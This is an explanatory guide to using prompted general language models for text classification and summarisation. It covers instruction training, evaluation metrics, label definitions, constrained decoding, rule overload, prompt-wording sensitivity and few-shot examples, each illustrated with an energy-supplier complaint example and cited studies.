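# Testing prompted general language models for classification and summarisation

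## Turning a general language model into a classifier or a summariser

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train very large ones, mostly on text from the web. People now use these models to sort documents into categories (classification) and to shorten long documents (summarisation). A hospital may want to sort its complaints by subject, or a historian may want to reduce each of a thousand letters to a paragraph. Until about 2020, either job usually required a program trained for that job alone. Now a person can describe the job in ordinary language and give the description, together with the document, to a general model, meaning a language model trained for no single task. This input is called the prompt. It contains the instructions, the definitions of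 any categories, perhaps some worked examples, and the document itself.

### From continuing text to following instructions

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain the arithmetic as a vastly enlarged logistic regression. From the text so far the model computes a long list of numbers, h, which encodes patterns in that text. Every token t in the vocabulary has a list of learned weights of the same length, w_t. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token a score, w_t · h, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

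P(next token = t) = exp(w_t · h) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

A general language model can classify or summarise if the prompt makes a category or a summary the likely continuation. If a text ends with "Category of this complaint:", the likely continuations are names of categories. If an article ends with "TL;DR:", the likely continuation is a short version of the article, because that is what tends to follow those letters on the web. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well this approach works with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They set tasks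 purely as text and did not change the parameters. Some prompts contained only an instruction (zero-shot), while others also included worked examples, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). GPT-3 came close to systems trained for the purpose on some tasks and did badly on others.

The method's weakness is that a model trained only to continue text follows an instruction only when that is the likely continuation. For example, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked the original GPT-3 to summarise an article about a £140,000 handbag. It produced a paragraph that wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world, then added the question "What is the main idea of the article?" This is a reasonable continuation, since school worksheets look like that, but it fails as a summary.

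The remedy was more training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the first model to produce outputs that the second scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In tasks such as summarisation, where the output should contain only information from the input, the rate of invented content fell from 41% to 21%. Only 4.2% of the prompts in the ranking data asked for a summary and 3.5% for a classification, so the training taught the model to follow instructions in general rather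 than to do either task in particular.

Zhang and colleagues had people rate the coherence of models' news summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. The untuned 175-billion-parameter model averaged 2.65, while an instruction-trained model of about 350 million parameters averaged 4.02. Every widely sold general model now gets instruction training.

### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose an energy supplier wants to sort its complaints into four categories. Someone writes this prompt, and a short program inserts each complaint at the end of it:

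> Assign the complaint below to one category. Billing: charges, payments and refunds. Supply: loss of gas or electricity. Safety: any danger to people, such as a smell of gas. Other: anything else. If more than one category fits, choose the one that covers the problem the customer most needs fixed. Answer with the category name only.
>
> Complaint: You took my June payment twice, and the man on the phone told me to wait for next month's bill.

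The model computes probabilities for what comes next. For example, "Billing" might get 0.91 and "Other" 0.07, with the remaining 0.02 spread over the rest of the vocabulary, including tokens that don't begin any category name. The program then chooses "Billing". A member of staff who has not seen the model's answer has also filed the complaint under Billing, which is therefore the reference label. The two match, so the case scores 1; a mismatch would have scored 0. Accuracy is the average score over a few hundred complaints.

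The 0.91 is the probability of a word in a text. Only a comparison with reference labels can show how often answers given with that probability are right. More generally, Fang and colleagues point out that the model returns the most likely continuation, which need not be the correct label.

If the instructions are changed to "Summarise the complaint in one sentence for the billing team," the same model, without any change to its parameters, returns something like "Customer reports a double charge for June and wants it corrected before the next bill." There is no longer a single right answer to match against, so scoring the summary requires other criteria, above all faithfulness, which is whether the source supports everything in the summary. This example is not fully faithful, because the customer never mentioned a correction before the next bill.

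Prompts in real use have the same parts. *Ticket routing*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a prompt for sorting customer requests into three categories. The prompt contains nine worked examples and an instruction to write out some reasoning before the label. In *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, Koh, Wong and colleagues (2025) used a single prompt to get a one-sentence summary of each complaint and then a category letter. They ran it on 1,816 complaints from seven public clinics in Singapore.

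### The trained classifier, and why people pass it over

The older method is to train a model on labelled data. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) trained a small language model of 149 million parameters on 170,623 terrorist incidents already labelled by attack type. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor. The finished classifier outputs nine scores between 0 and 1, one for each attack type. It can misclassify an incident, but it cannot produce text instead of scores. Adding a tenth category would require new labels and new training.

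A prompted model is not limited to a fixed set of labels. Adding a category takes one more sentence in the prompt, but the model also keeps abilities that classification doesn't need. It may answer "This looks like a billing matter" where the program expected one word, or follow an instruction that somebody wrote inside a complaint. Some vendors now restrict what the model can return. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested a product called Jev that takes a text and a list of options and returns only a probability for each option. This prevents stray text, but the product can still give the highest probability to the wrong option.

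Prompting a general model mostly saves on preparation. According to Meher, it needs no training data, no graphics processor and little expertise, and the first results arrive within minutes. Anthropic, which sells such models, adds that prompting suits categories that are likely to change. A general model can also be cheap to run. Šuppa and Kopčan paid a median of $0.05 per 1,000 items. But a trained classifier can be far cheaper once it exists. In Central European University's *44% Accuracy Without a Single Training Example* (2026), a course page on sorting American consumer complaints, the trained classifier cost 800 times less per prediction than Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

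Prompting a general model instead of training a classifier often reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends on the labelled data available for training. The lesson *Evaluating prompts*, from an online course on building a classifier with a language model, uses a random sample of 250 grant recipients labelled by hand. A conventional classifier trained on two thirds of them got 87% of the remaining 83 right, and a prompted model got 96%. In the Central European University comparison, which had 58,000 labelled complaints in 113 categories, the trained classifier did better, with 56.6% against 44% for the prompted model. Meher also found that trained classifiers did better on 2,000 incidents, where the best scored 79.7% and the best of six prompted models scored 65.85%. Those six had a single plain prompt with no examples. Meher grants that more work on the prompt would probably have helped,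 but would have sacrificed the convenience that made prompting attractive.

In the widest comparison so far, Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the methods of 24 published papers with Jev. Given a prompt and no labelled data, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the published method had learned from the paper's own labelled data. They attribute the most common kind of shortfall to annotation conventions that the label's name does not reveal. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev interpreted the label literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150. The diagnosis is partly a matter of judgement, since a language model drafted the causes and one of the two researchers checked them, but it fits other findings. *State of the Art in Text Classification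 for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that prompted models matched or beat a trained one on sentiment but mostly did worse on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. In the consumer complaints, Opus 4.6 correctly classified every case of "Fraud or scam" but none of "Deposits and withdrawals".

Users lose little by prompting when their categories match the ordinary meaning of the category names. Users who define categories by their own rules have to write those rules into the prompt or collect labelled examples. With 500 labelled examples, Šuppa and Kopčan closed a median of 72% of the gap by rewriting the questions and calibrating the answers, and 97% by training an open model.

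Fang and colleagues warn of two problems besides accuracy. A company may change a hosted model without notice, so last month's test may have been run on a model that no longer exists. For a small project, labelling everything by hand can still be cheaper.

### Sets of cases and ways to count

All these comparisons rest on labelled cases, which are divided into a development set and a test set. People use the development set while they write the prompt and choose between versions of it. They keep the test set aside and use it only to score the finished prompt. The separation matters because choosing the version that scores best is a way of fitting the prompt to the development cases. If ten prompts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 86% on the same 100 cases by luck alone, but about 80% on a fresh test set.

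A test suite is a collection of cases or checks, each chosen to test a particular behaviour. The energy supplier's suite might include a long message that rants about a bill and mentions a smell of gas in its last line. A suite can expose faults that a random sample would rarely catch. But because its cases aren't a random sample, the share the model passes does not estimate how often it will be right in ordinary use.

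Accuracy is a poor way to score a test set when a category is rare. Suppose the supplier tests its prompt on 1,000 complaints, of which 50 belong under Safety.

| | Truly Safety | Truly something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers Safety | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Model answers something else | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is how common the class is among the inputs: 50 / 1,000, or 5%.
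- Accuracy, here for the question "Safety or not?", is the share of all answers that are right: (40 + 890) / 1,000, or 93%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true Safety complaints that the model puts under Safety: 40 / 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of the other complaints that it keeps out: 890 / 950, or about 94%.
- Precision is the share of the complaints it puts under Safety that belong there: 40 / 100, or 40%.
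- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80), or about 0.53.

A program that never answered Safety would have an accuracy of 95%, two percentage points higher than the model's, but would miss every gas leak. The same problem occurs with real data. Of the 1,816 complaints that Koh and colleagues studied, 84 involved moderate harm to a patient, so a model that never used that category would have had an accuracy of 95.4%. Two of their three models reached 95.5%, with F1 scores of 0.28 and 0.15.

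Precision also depends on the base rate. If a cold winter raised Safety complaints from 5% to 20% of the total while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, precision would rise from 40% to about 76%, even though the model had not improved. A new user therefore learns very little from a precision figure without its base rate.

### Three things that "it can be trusted" may mean

Someone who reports a good score usually goes on to say that the model can be trusted with the job. That may mean that it did well on the cases tested, that it will do as well on average on similar cases, or that it will not fail badly on any case.

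Once people accept the reference labels, the first claim can be checked by counting, but the second also covers cases that were not counted. *New Report* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed set of questions in a test from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they have to allow for which questions happened to be in the test. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while it remains uncertain which is better on the population. To apply its result from the 1,000 tested complaints to next month's, the supplier needs some reason to think that the two sets are alike. Statisticians call one exact form of that assumption exchangeability.

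Average accuracy cannot establish the third claim. The supplier's model was 93% accurate but still sent ten safety complaints to the wrong desk in the test, and even a perfect score on the thousand test cases would not guarantee that it handled the next one correctly. The claim is also harder to support for a general model than for a trained classifier, which can do no worse than choose the wrong label from a known list. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, as discussed below.

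## Instructions and output rules, and how much their wording matters

A test score applies to a model and prompt in combination, so if the energy supplier rewrites its prompt, the old score no longer applies to the system it runs. The supplier's short prompt already has the same parts as a long one: a statement of the task, a definition of each category, a rule for complaints that fit more than one category, and an instruction about the form of the answer. Researchers expand these parts, sometimes to well over a thousand words, and several groups have measured the effect of the extra text.

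### The task statement

The simplest prompts contain no instruction, only the text followed by a cue such as "Sentiment:". *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten such prompts with ten that named the task and listed the labels. An instruction-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters correctly classified film reviews as positive or negative 14% of the time on average with the simplest prompts and 91% with the fuller ones.

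Most of that gap comes from the form of the replies. A program searched each reply for a label and gave credit only if it found exactly one. After a bare cue, the models often went on describing the film instead. The researchers therefore also scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the label words as the next token. For the version of the same model without instruction training, bare prompts averaged 4% by the first method and 69% by the second, while fuller prompts averaged 73% and 85%. Naming the task did not always help, though. When the models sorted news stories by subject, the fuller prompts did worse than the bare ones by the second method.

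### Label definitions

A definition helps most when the label's name does not already convey the meaning. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested this in *Much Ado about Prompting* with codebooks, the manuals that researchers write for people who label texts by hand. In one task, the labeller decides whether a chat message from an economic game is a promise or empty talk. In the other two, the labeller rates how far a player reasons about the other players. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Each model received either a one-line description of the categories or the full codebook, which typically has 6 to 15 points per category and also explains the experiment and, for the reasoning levels, the theory. The table gives the percentage of messages on which the model matched the human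 label, first with the one-line description and then with the full codebook.

| Model | Promises | Reasoning levels, voting game | Reasoning levels, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 47.4 → 81.3 | 49.6 → 81.0 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 → 64.3 | 52.5 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 68.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 → 66.2 | 50.1 → 83.0 | 43.6 → 74.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 → 63.3 | 53.1 → 70.8 | 38.8 → 64.4 |

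The full text made little difference for "promise", which is an everyday word. It helped every model a great deal with the reasoning levels, which come from a technical scheme that few people outside game theory use. Extra reasoning was a poor substitute for the missing text. When GPT 5.4 reasoned at length before answering the one-line prompt, its accuracy fell by 11.5 points on the voting game and rose by 19.7 on the coordination games, where the full text had added 31.4. With the full text, extra reasoning brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks.

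These gains show that definitions can help, but not that a model follows a definition that conflicts with the label's name, because the two normally lead to the same answer. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separated the two by swapping definitions between labels. In the supplier's prompt, this would mean defining "Billing" as "loss of gas or electricity" and "Supply" as "charges, payments and refunds". A model that followed the definitions would then file a double charge under Supply.

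The models mostly did not follow the swapped definitions. On American news reports of protests, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model followed them 11% of the time and kept to the original pairing 56% of the time. For sentences from party manifestos, which had 49 possible labels, the figures were 3% and 30%. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, they were 13% and 21%, and most of the answers fitted neither pairing. Training two such models on labelled examples from each task raised their ordinary scores but also increased their adherence to the original labels by 5 to 29 percentage points.

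The swap is an unusual test, since a person who found "Billing" defined as a loss of gas might well assume a printing error and ignore the definition. The experiment also used small models, and it did not test the more common case in which a researcher draws the boundary of a familiar category somewhat differently. With the correct definition beside each name, the full codebook raised the weighted F1 score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.59 to 0.70 on the Pakistani reports and from 0.44 to 0.49 on the manifestos, but lowered it slightly on the protests. Still, the result of the swap fits the case of "Incitement to Violence" described above, where the model took the label's name literally. Someone who uses a familiar word in an unusual sense would do better to choose a different word than to rely on the definition.

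### Rules for borderline cases

However good the definitions are, some texts will fit two of them. For example, a customer may write that the supplier cut off the gas over a bill already paid. The supplier's prompt includes a rule to choose the problem the customer most needs fixed, so this complaint goes under Supply. Without that rule, two careful members of staff might file it differently, and a test would count one of their answers as an error.

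*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that such gaps in the instructions affect people and models alike. In this 2026 study, researchers gave the codebooks from 14 political science papers to 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. The models disagreed with the students mostly on texts that also divided the students. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, disagreement fell among the people and among the more capable models. The researchers suggest running several models on the same texts and reading those on which the models differ. These texts are likely to need another rule, which a person still has to decide on.

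Adding text to a prompt eventually stops helping. When Çelebi and Penczynski lengthened their codebooks by 50% to 275%, the accuracy of GPT 5.4 did not change significantly, whether the added text was relevant explanation or irrelevant. Long prompts could reduce the accuracy of the smaller models, which did best on the voting game with the full category definitions and only a quarter, or none, of the background material.

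### The output format and constrained decoding

A program that sends complaints to the right desk needs exactly one of four words. The prompt can ask for this, as the supplier's does, but the model may still write a sentence. Constrained decoding removes the possibility. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted answer and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again:

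P_c(t) = P(t) / Z if token t is permitted, and 0 if it is not

Suppose a customer complains that the call centre was rude, which belongs under Other. The model gives a probability of 0.60 to "This", the start of a sentence such as "This looks like a billing matter", 0.22 to "Billing", 0.14 to "Other", 0.03 to "Supply" and 0.01 to "Safety". The software blocks "This" and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.40, so "Billing" gets 0.55 and "Other" 0.35. The program receives "Billing", a valid but incorrect label, because blocking tokens that don't start a label guarantees the format without changing the order of the labels.

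When labels have several tokens, the constraint can also produce a label that the model rates as unlikely. Suppose the permitted labels are "Gas leak", "Gas bill" and "Power cut", and the complaint is about electricity that failed while an engineer was fitting a gas meter. The model gives 0.6 to "Gas", mostly as the start of "Gas meter", and 0.4 to "Power". Both words can start a permitted label, so the software takes "Gas". It then blocks "meter", which had a probability of 0.95, leaving "leak" at 0.03 and "bill" at 0.02, so the answer is "Gas leak". Without the constraint, "Gas leak" had a probability of 0.6 × 0.03, or about 0.02, compared with about 0.4 for "Power cut".

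Even so, there is a proof that the constraint cannot reduce expected accuracy, provided that it permits the correct answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) sets it out. Let Y* be the correct answer, T tokens long. The constraint divides the probability of each of its tokens by that step's Z, which is never more than 1:

P_c(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

In the call-centre example, the chance of drawing "Other" at random rises from 0.14 to 0.35. The proviso is usually harmless when the constraint governs only the layout of an answer, but in classification the constraint lists the possible answers. If the supplier's list had no "Other", the model would have to give the rudeness complaint a wrong label.

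Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, tested the effect of restricting a model's output to valid labels, using six models and four public classification datasets. When Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they describe, sorted bank customers' queries without this constraint, only 6.6% of its answers were valid labels and 4.8% were correct. With the constraint, every answer was valid, but only 24.8% were correct. A constrained version had the best accuracy in 21 of the 24 pairings of model and dataset.

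Accuracy fell in some comparisons. On CLINC150, a set of user requests, the larger Qwen3-8B dropped from 72.4% to 63.0% when the constraint was applied. The proof assumes that only a text identical to the correct answer counts as correct, but a program that reads free text can also find the right label in a longer reply, which the constraint forbids. This probably explains the apparent conflict with the proof, since the same model reached 73.8% when it could reason freely first and the constraint applied only to the final label.

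### The humanities grants

In 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used a prompt that set a strict output format but did not define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), the category it was meant to detect. DOGE was reviewing grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, and three scholarly associations whose members had lost grants sued. In March 2026 one of them, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), published documents that the plaintiffs had obtained through the lawsuit. According to ACLS, a DOGE official named Justin Fox sent ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt also required a factual reply of under 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation, and it ruled out two stock phrases.

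Apart from the question itself, the rules in this prompt cover only the form of the reply. The prompt doesn't define what counts as DEI, so the model had to supply a meaning. The words "at all" broaden the question by an unspecified amount. A history of a segregated school relates to diversity in some sense, and so does a museum's plan to put ramps at its entrance. The order of the reply also matters because a model generates text in sequence. Unless the model does hidden reasoning first, an explanation that follows the verdict cannot have influenced that verdict.

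Without a definition of DEI, accuracy also can't be measured. Scoring the answers requires reference labels, and two people with different ideas of DEI would label the grants differently. ACLS's list of 39 exhibits does not mention any test of the prompt on labelled grants.

ACLS, which is a party to the case, calls the process flawed, and its list also shows that ChatGPT was only part of that process. Fox drew up a "Detection List" of keywords, including "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality". He also marked as DEI every grant that the agency's staff had flagged as at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology. The court's ruling of 7 May 2026 concerned viewpoint discrimination and the officials' legal authority to end the grants. It did not decide whether ChatGPT had classified the grants accurately.

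### What happens as rules accumulate

Writing more rules can guard against the harm done by a missing definition, but a model may not follow them all. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew random sets of instructions from a pool of 22 and asked three models to give written advice while obeying them. Typical instructions were to stay under 50 words, to use the word "therefore", or to reply in JSON, a strict data format. A program checked whether the models followed each instruction. With a single instruction, all three models complied about 96% of the time. With five, they still followed more than 80% of the instructions. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

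Part of this fall comes from the test's design. The researchers did not remove contradictions, and 15 of the 231 possible pairs of instructions contradict each other. For example, one instruction sets a maximum of 50 words and another a minimum of 150. If a set contains 20 different instructions out of the 22, it has an 82% chance of including both, or (20 × 19) / (22 × 21). The instruction to reply in JSON conflicts with nine others, so a model that obeys it must break any of those nine that are also in the set. But models also failed on some compatible pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, never produced exactly five bullet points together with a section on assumptions.

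Rewriting the set of instructions as an organised checklist, with notes on which rule should take priority in a conflict, raised compliance by 11 points for GPT-5-mini but made no reliable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models drop instructions without showing an error message, so users find out only by checking the output.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, mostly words to include or avoid. The share of essays that obeyed every rule ranged across models from 59% to 94% with 10 rules and from 9% to 31% with 40. With 80 rules, no model exceeded 2%. This share falls quickly even when a model usually follows each rule. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would follow all of them in 0.95^80, or 1.7%, of its essays. The result is a warning for anyone who needs every rule obeyed at once,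 but it does not show that models ignore long lists of rules.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tried to measure the limit using more uniform rules. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules are about equally hard and don't conflict. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19.

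None of these experiments involved classification. Rules for writing usually all apply to every output, whereas most rules in a classification prompt apply only to certain inputs. For example, a rule about the smell of gas does not apply to a complaint about a double charge. The closest evidence comes from the codebooks of Çelebi and Penczynski. Their full prompt for the voting game had 6 to 15 points for each of four reasoning levels, or 24 to 60 in total, and all four models did much better with it than with one line. However, Kutomanov cites a 2025 benchmark built from the instructions of real software agents, many of them conditional, in which even the best model fully obeyed fewer than 30% of the prompts. A long list of rules can therefore improve average accuracy even if the model misses some of them. To find out which rules it misses, the supplier needs test cases that trigger each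 one.

### The dispute over rewording

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups reported that a model's score could depend heavily on the prompt's layout, which ought to make no difference. The most quoted figure, which Eliav repeats, comes from a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues. They changed only spacing, separators and capital letters, and accuracy on some models moved by as much as 76 percentage points. If every model and task were this sensitive, we could learn very little from testing one prompt about how it would perform with slightly different formatting.

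Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of how this can happen. Inside the model, each prompt becomes a list of numbers, h. For two prompts with the same meaning, a first-order approximation limits the difference in the log probability of the next token:

|Δ log P| ≤ ‖∇ log P‖ × ‖Δh‖

The first factor is how steeply the log probability changes with h, and the second is the distance between the two lists. The limit would shrink if a model brought prompts with the same meaning close together, but in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters the distance grew from layer to layer, from almost 0 to about 70. A high limit allows a large difference but does not prove that there is one, and the approximation is good only for small distances. However, when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to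 wording, which supports their account. They tested only small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the scoring method produced much of the reported sensitivity to wording. They gave seven models school science questions, each in 12 wordings. A common scoring method ignores the model's written reply and compares the probabilities of the answer options. With that method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written replies matched the correct answer, the standard deviation was half a point. On mathematics problems, a carefully written scoring program gave results about as steady as the judge's, so the scorer does not have to be a language model, as long as it can recognise a correct answer in whatever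 form it comes.

The averages varied less across wordings than the individual answers did, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Human annotators checked a sample of replies across six sets of questions. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 wordings changed whether the reply was judged right or wrong. In research, prompt choice explains little of the error in conclusions. These changes also may not matter to a supplier that only wants to count billing complaints, but they matter if it uses the answers to route each complaint, since a report of a gas leak could go to the wrong desk.

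In classification, constrained decoding also has a drawback. When applied to a model's first word, it picks the most probable label and ignores what the model would otherwise have written, which makes it similar to the scoring method that Hua and colleagues criticise. If the prompt makes a full-sentence answer likely, the label words have tiny probabilities, and trivial changes in wording can change their ranking. Pecher and colleagues found such low probabilities with bare prompts. A clear instruction to answer with only the label probably removes much of the problem, because it gives the labels most of the probability before the software blocks any other words.

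Çelebi and Penczynski provide the strongest evidence that layout and wording matter little for classification, at least with long prompts and capable models. They presented the same content in five layouts, from headings and bullet points to plain text, and compared the usual layout with each of the other four on three tasks, for 12 comparisons per model. With one-line definitions, layout made a significant difference in 6 of the 12 comparisons for the small Qwen model and 3 for GPT 5.4. With the full codebook, those counts fell to 0 and 1. Paraphrasing the full text changed accuracy by less than one point for every model when the prompt contained no examples. Where layout did matter, no layout was consistently best.

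These results have limits, some of which the two economists acknowledge. The texts come from laboratory games with a narrow vocabulary, and the codebooks are unusually precise. The economists scored only messages on which two human annotators had agreed, which removes the doubtful cases, where a small change in wording is most likely to change an answer. They also counted a difference only if it would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. On the 493 messages from the voting game, a change of three percentage points is about 15 messages and could easily miss that threshold.

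Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, asked whether people would do any better, using more subjective tasks such as rating how offensive a comment is or naming the emotion in a text. Five openly available models answered each version of each question 100 times. The human part was smaller, covering two of the tasks, about a tenth of the texts and ten versions of the instructions, with ten people answering for each pairing of text and version. The researchers measured how far each change to the instructions shifted the spread of answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

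Replacing the labels with alternatives changed the answers of both people and models. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels generally affected the models more, although reversing the order also produced a statistically significant change in people's ratings of offensiveness. The comparison is rough because results from ten people are much noisier than results from 100 runs of a model. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the most stable.

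Çelebi and Penczynski found that presentation hardly affects a capable model's results, while Li and colleagues found marked shifts. The two experiments differ in almost everything that could explain this. Li and colleagues used older and mostly smaller models, prompts of a sentence or two, and texts on which people often disagree. They also changed the labels and their order, which Çelebi and Penczynski left alone. Renaming a label is hardly a cosmetic change, given how closely the models in the swapping experiment followed the names. Neither experiment shows how a different order of labels would affect a capable model with a full codebook on doubtful texts.

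A user can check for this instability without reference labels by running a few paraphrases of the prompt on the same inputs and counting the answers that change. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that consistent answers across paraphrases are a sign that the prompt contains enough information. They may be right, but a model that classifies by the label's name instead of its definition will also give the same answer every time.

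## Few-shot examples in the prompt

A prompt can include examples of the task as well as a description of it. For instance, the energy supplier might put four old complaints, each with its category, before the new one. These few-shot examples change which continuation is likely because they are part of the text the model continues, but they do not train the model.

### What an example can convey

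Examples show the form of the answer. If each example complaint ends with "Category:" and a single word, the model will probably give a single word for the new complaint too. An example summary can also show length and tone. Examples show the labels they include, which may not be all of them, and suggest how common each label is.

Including one example per category can mislead the model about how common each category is. With four categories, Safety makes up a quarter of the examples but only 5% of the supplier's complaints. Drawing the examples at random would match the real frequencies on average but could leave Safety out. A random sample of 20 complaints has a 36% chance of containing no Safety complaint (0.95^20).

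Examples can also settle borderline cases that a definition leaves open. Suppose a customer with a prepayment meter writes: "I topped up yesterday, the credit never arrived, and now the heating is off." The supplier's rule is to choose the problem the customer most needs fixed. That could be the heating, or it could be the missing credit, which would bring the heating back. The supplier might add either of these examples:

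> My top-up hasn't reached the meter and the lights have gone out. Category: Billing
>
> The meter cut us off last night although I had paid. Category: Supply

The Billing and Supply examples each make the model more likely to give the new complaint the same label as the example, but neither includes a reason for its label. The Supply example fits a rule that losing power outranks any problem with payment, but it also fits a rule that everything to do with meters belongs under Supply. The supplier can state which rule it means in a definition.

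*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposes that examples work by helping the model infer which task the prompt sets. In a simple version, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible rule:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

Suppose filing by cause and filing by what the customer has lost start out equally likely, and the Billing example has a probability of 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. One example raises the probability of filing by cause from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. More examples would bring it closer to 1 without ever reaching it, so Supply always remains a possible answer. Constrained decoding, by contrast, sets the probability of a forbidden answer to zero.

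The order of the examples makes no difference in this calculation, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. But order can affect real models. Even in the paper's own experiments on artificial data, accuracy varied widely with the order, and in some settings models did worse with a few examples than with none.

### Order, balance and wrong labels

Early experiments with GPT-3 made few-shot prompting look unstable. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) put four labelled film reviews in the prompt and asked a 2.7-billion-parameter version to classify others as positive or negative. With one set of four reviews, changing only their order raised accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

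They traced much of this to the model's tendency to choose labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. After three positive examples and a final negative one, the model called nearly 90% of reviews negative, although half of the test reviews were positive. In a task about facts, 50.2% of its answers repeated one from the examples, about twice as many as should have.

They corrected for the model's bias toward one label by measuring it and dividing it out. With one prompt, the model gave the meaningless input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and 38.2% of being negative. Suppose a real review gets 60% and 40%. Dividing each by the figure for "N/A" gives 0.97 for positive and 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

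Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples and found similar swings. How well an order worked with one model did not indicate how well it would work with another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version.

Later measurements mostly show smaller effects. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, most of them small, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy varied across orders of the same set with an average standard deviation of about 2 points, nearly as much as when the examples were replaced. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten orders would differ by about 6 points. *OptiSeq* (2025) reports a larger fluctuation, about 17 points, for classification with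 three examples. The number of examples may explain part of the difference, since the classification prompts in *Order Matters* had 8 to 28. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that order matters less in classification as the number of examples grows. None of these papers tested classification on the leading models of its time, so a user still has reason to try a few orders on the development set.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Classification scores fell by only 2.6 points on average. Some random labels are correct by chance, so the researchers also tried examples whose labels were all wrong. One model, GPT-J, then lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples. Other changes often lowered scores more. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source lowered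 most models' scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing the labels, the kind of text and the format.

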